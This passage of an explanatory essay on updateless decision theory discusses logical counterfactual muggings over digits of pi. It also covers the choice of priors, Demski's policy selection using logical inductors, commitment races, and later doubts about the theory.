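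It is also harder to be sure that the offer is fair. As with the coin, the offer is fair only if Omega didn't approach you because of the result, but you may also wonder how it chose the 10,001st digit. If it picked the position at random, that choice was the chance event, and the offer is equivalent to the original one. In another possible world, Omega picked the 10,000th digit, which is 8, and you won. One of Cousin_it's commenters argues that any fair version contains an ordinary chance event like this.

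Paying may appeal partly because it is profitable over many games. About half of pi's digits seem to be even, so anyone who meets many Omegas, each using a different digit, will grow rich by paying. This reason doesn't depend on impossible worlds, but it also doesn't apply if Omega was always going to use this digit and will never return.

### Predicting what you would do if a falsehood were true

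Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8. It owes you $10,000 if you would have paid had the digit been odd. But you would have checked, and found an 8. A commenter on Cousin_it's post thinks the offer is therefore not well defined, because Omega has to predict what you would do after correctly verifying something false.

Nesov answers that Omega can alter a copy of your decision procedure. Suppose you follow the rule "work out the digit, and pay if it is odd". If Omega ran the rule unchanged, it would get an 8 and you wouldn't pay. Instead, Omega replaces the result of the calculation with "odd" and runs the rest. The altered copy pays, so you get the $10,000.

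Predicting what you would do if the digit were different is straightforward if the digit matters at only one point in your reasoning. But a fact such as "1 is odd" may enter almost everywhere, and it is unclear what Omega should change. Dai argues that even for the digit of pi there is no objective answer to what you would do, so the prediction must depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. If you knew those details and the prize were large enough, you would rewrite yourself to make Omega's calculation favour you. He sees no such difficulty if Omega predicts what you would do on being *told* that the digit was odd, because Omega can simulate telling you that. However, that version assumes you don't check the digit yourself.

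Dai also points out that the altered copy might be you. If your calculation gives an odd digit, you don't know whether the digit is odd or whether it is even and Omega has tampered with the result. Paying then makes sense for much the same reason as it did for someone who might be in Omega's simulation, and you don't have to believe that pi could have been different. This defence works only if Omega makes its predictions by running altered copies.

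Another suggestion is that Omega could believe whichever of "if the digit is odd, she pays" and "if the digit is odd, she refuses" has the shorter proof, since both can be proved when the digit is even. A proof that goes through the agent's reasoning will usually be shorter than one that computes thousands of digits and derives a contradiction. Dai objects that some digits might have very short proofs, and sees no reason an agent should lose the prize because of that.

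In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein listed *logical counterfactuals*, statements about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, among recent insights that might lead to a better decision theory. Anyone who wants to pay Omega because of its prediction still needs some account of these counterfactuals, unless the problem describes how Omega makes its prediction.

### How much reasoning to leave out

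Someone who pays because of her prior must use probabilities from before she computed the digit. If she doesn't go back far enough, those probabilities already include the answer, and paying is worth −$100. If she goes back to before she had done any reasoning, she may not know enough arithmetic to tell that an expected gain of $4,950 is better than zero.

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes an ideal starting point. It would have to include knowledge of the consequences of different policies and be able to use the results of later calculations, without itself incorporating new mathematical facts. He calls this a "thin" prior and asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" He doesn't mind if the prior contains some mathematics from the start. The agent would then refuse to pay in muggings based on those facts, but it would never have wanted to pay in them.

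An agent also mustn't ignore the digit every time. Suppose that someone offers you a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the digit is even. Judged from ignorance, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Ticket | Omega's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without using the digit | $10 | $4,950 |
| Work out the digit and accept only if it is even | $30 | $0 |

The agent should use the digit when she considers the ticket and ignore it when Omega asks for money. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which describes discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to design a program that does both. Its solution adapts Dai's idea of having the agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an answer directly.

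The agent starts with several theories of arithmetic, some of which may be inconsistent. One might include the claim that the digit is even and another the claim that it is odd. The agent samples random proofs, with probabilities that depend on their length, and discards the invalid ones. The probability that running a program would earn the agent a particular amount of money is the fraction of the remaining proofs about that program's payoff that prove that amount. The agent runs the program with the highest expected value. This gives a definite probability to outcomes in impossible worlds, but someone still has to choose the theories and their weights.

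### Demski's policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise that uses two stages of the same agent's reasoning. The agent runs a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. These probabilities are prices in a market where simulated traders bet on the statements, and they improve as the program runs. P_n denotes the probabilities at stage n, and f(n) denotes some much earlier stage.

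1. The agent runs the market to stage f(n).
2. Using the probabilities at that stage, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a rule for turning P_n into an action.
3. It runs the market on to stage n and does what the policy prescribes.

In most problems, the early stage can choose the policy "do whatever looks best at stage n", so the agent benefits from everything it has learned. For Omega's offer, if the early stage can't yet predict the digit, it will choose the policy of paying.

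In one of Demski's examples, f(n) is the logarithm of n. If n is a million, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 14. Suppose the market settles Omega's digit at stage 100. The agent pays because it chose its policy before the digit was settled. If f(n) were the square root of n, the agent would choose at stage 1,000, when it already knew the digit, and would refuse to pay.

The same method works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent is a better reasoner than the predictor. Suppose the predictor stops at stage 500. By stage one million, the agent can reproduce the predictor's whole calculation and knows what is in the closed box. If the agent used this knowledge to choose its act, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the closed box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy at stage 14, it can choose to take one box, and the predictor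 has time to work this out and put the million in. This is a stronger reason to decide early than Omega's offer, because the agent itself gets the money.

Demski calls his method "a dirty trick" because it doesn't say how early the agent should choose its policy. Choosing earlier lets the agent pay Omega even when the digit is easier to compute, but it also makes the agent take more absurd possibilities seriously and take longer to choose sensible policies. Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that the agent could look for muggings at the start and commit itself as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them.

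Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how long to wait. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, answered that choosing that earlier stage raises the same difficulty. A stage is too early if it hasn't learned enough and too late if it has learned too much. In general, you can't know which facts to learn before choosing a policy unless you have already thought about them or happened to start with the right prior. Soto concludes that the problem has no general solution, although some ways of choosing the stage may work well in the situations people actually face.

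### Later doubts

A defender of UDT can reply that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything. It can compute any digit of pi, as long as it then follows its best policy for using that digit. This is true, as the table above shows for a single digit. But the agent has to choose that policy using its early beliefs, so if those beliefs are foolish, it may use its later knowledge foolishly too.

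This is especially dangerous when two such agents deal with each other. Suppose two people must divide $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each would like to commit to demanding $80 before finding out what the other will do, since the other's best response is then to accept $20. If both commit, neither gets anything. Each also has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other person, because they might conclude that they ought to give in.

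Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists such *commitment races* as an unsolved problem. He writes that he isn't sure whether UDT is "even on the right track", and that it isn't clear how to build a working theory that ignores mathematical discoveries. He also asks how to define logical counterfactuals, and how people, who can't read their own source code, should judge whether someone else's decision depends on theirs.

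He also mentions a population of mostly UDT followers and a few CDT followers whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets $200 if both cooperate and $100 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $300 and the other player gets nothing. If 90% of the people are UDT followers who cooperate and the rest are CDT followers who defect, the UDT followers average about $180 each and the CDT followers about $280. A commenter replies that it is always an advantage to have others wrongly believe you are like them, whatever theory they follow. That explains the result, but it also means that a CDT follower in this population has no obvious reason to convert.

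Another researcher replied that Dai was too pessimistic. She thinks later mathematical work on learning agents suggests that UDT is "morally" correct, meaning that the intuition behind it and many of its recommendations are right even if none of the original formulations is. She regards the choice of prior as subjective, because every prior does well in some worlds and badly in others. Dai answered that he would find this unsatisfying, and that he still considered most of the problems wide open.

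Demski has also moved away from a fixed prior. A strict follower of UDT keeps paying even if Omega comes back every week to collect on the same result. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers the principle that an agent should eventually take account of any particular fact, even if this takes a long time. Policy selection would have this effect if n kept growing, because f(n) would eventually reach the stage that settles the digit. If f is the logarithm and the digit is settled at stage 100, however, n would have to reach about 10^43.

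In the same post, an imaginary opponent objects that any agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski answers that nobody had proved that an agent following UDT would want to stay as it is either, and that an agent with a very broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) on when agents that follow several versions of UDT would keep their decision procedures. But even an agent that would keep its procedure may have started from a bad prior. Demski argues that we are unsure which prior we should use, so we should keep learning about that too.
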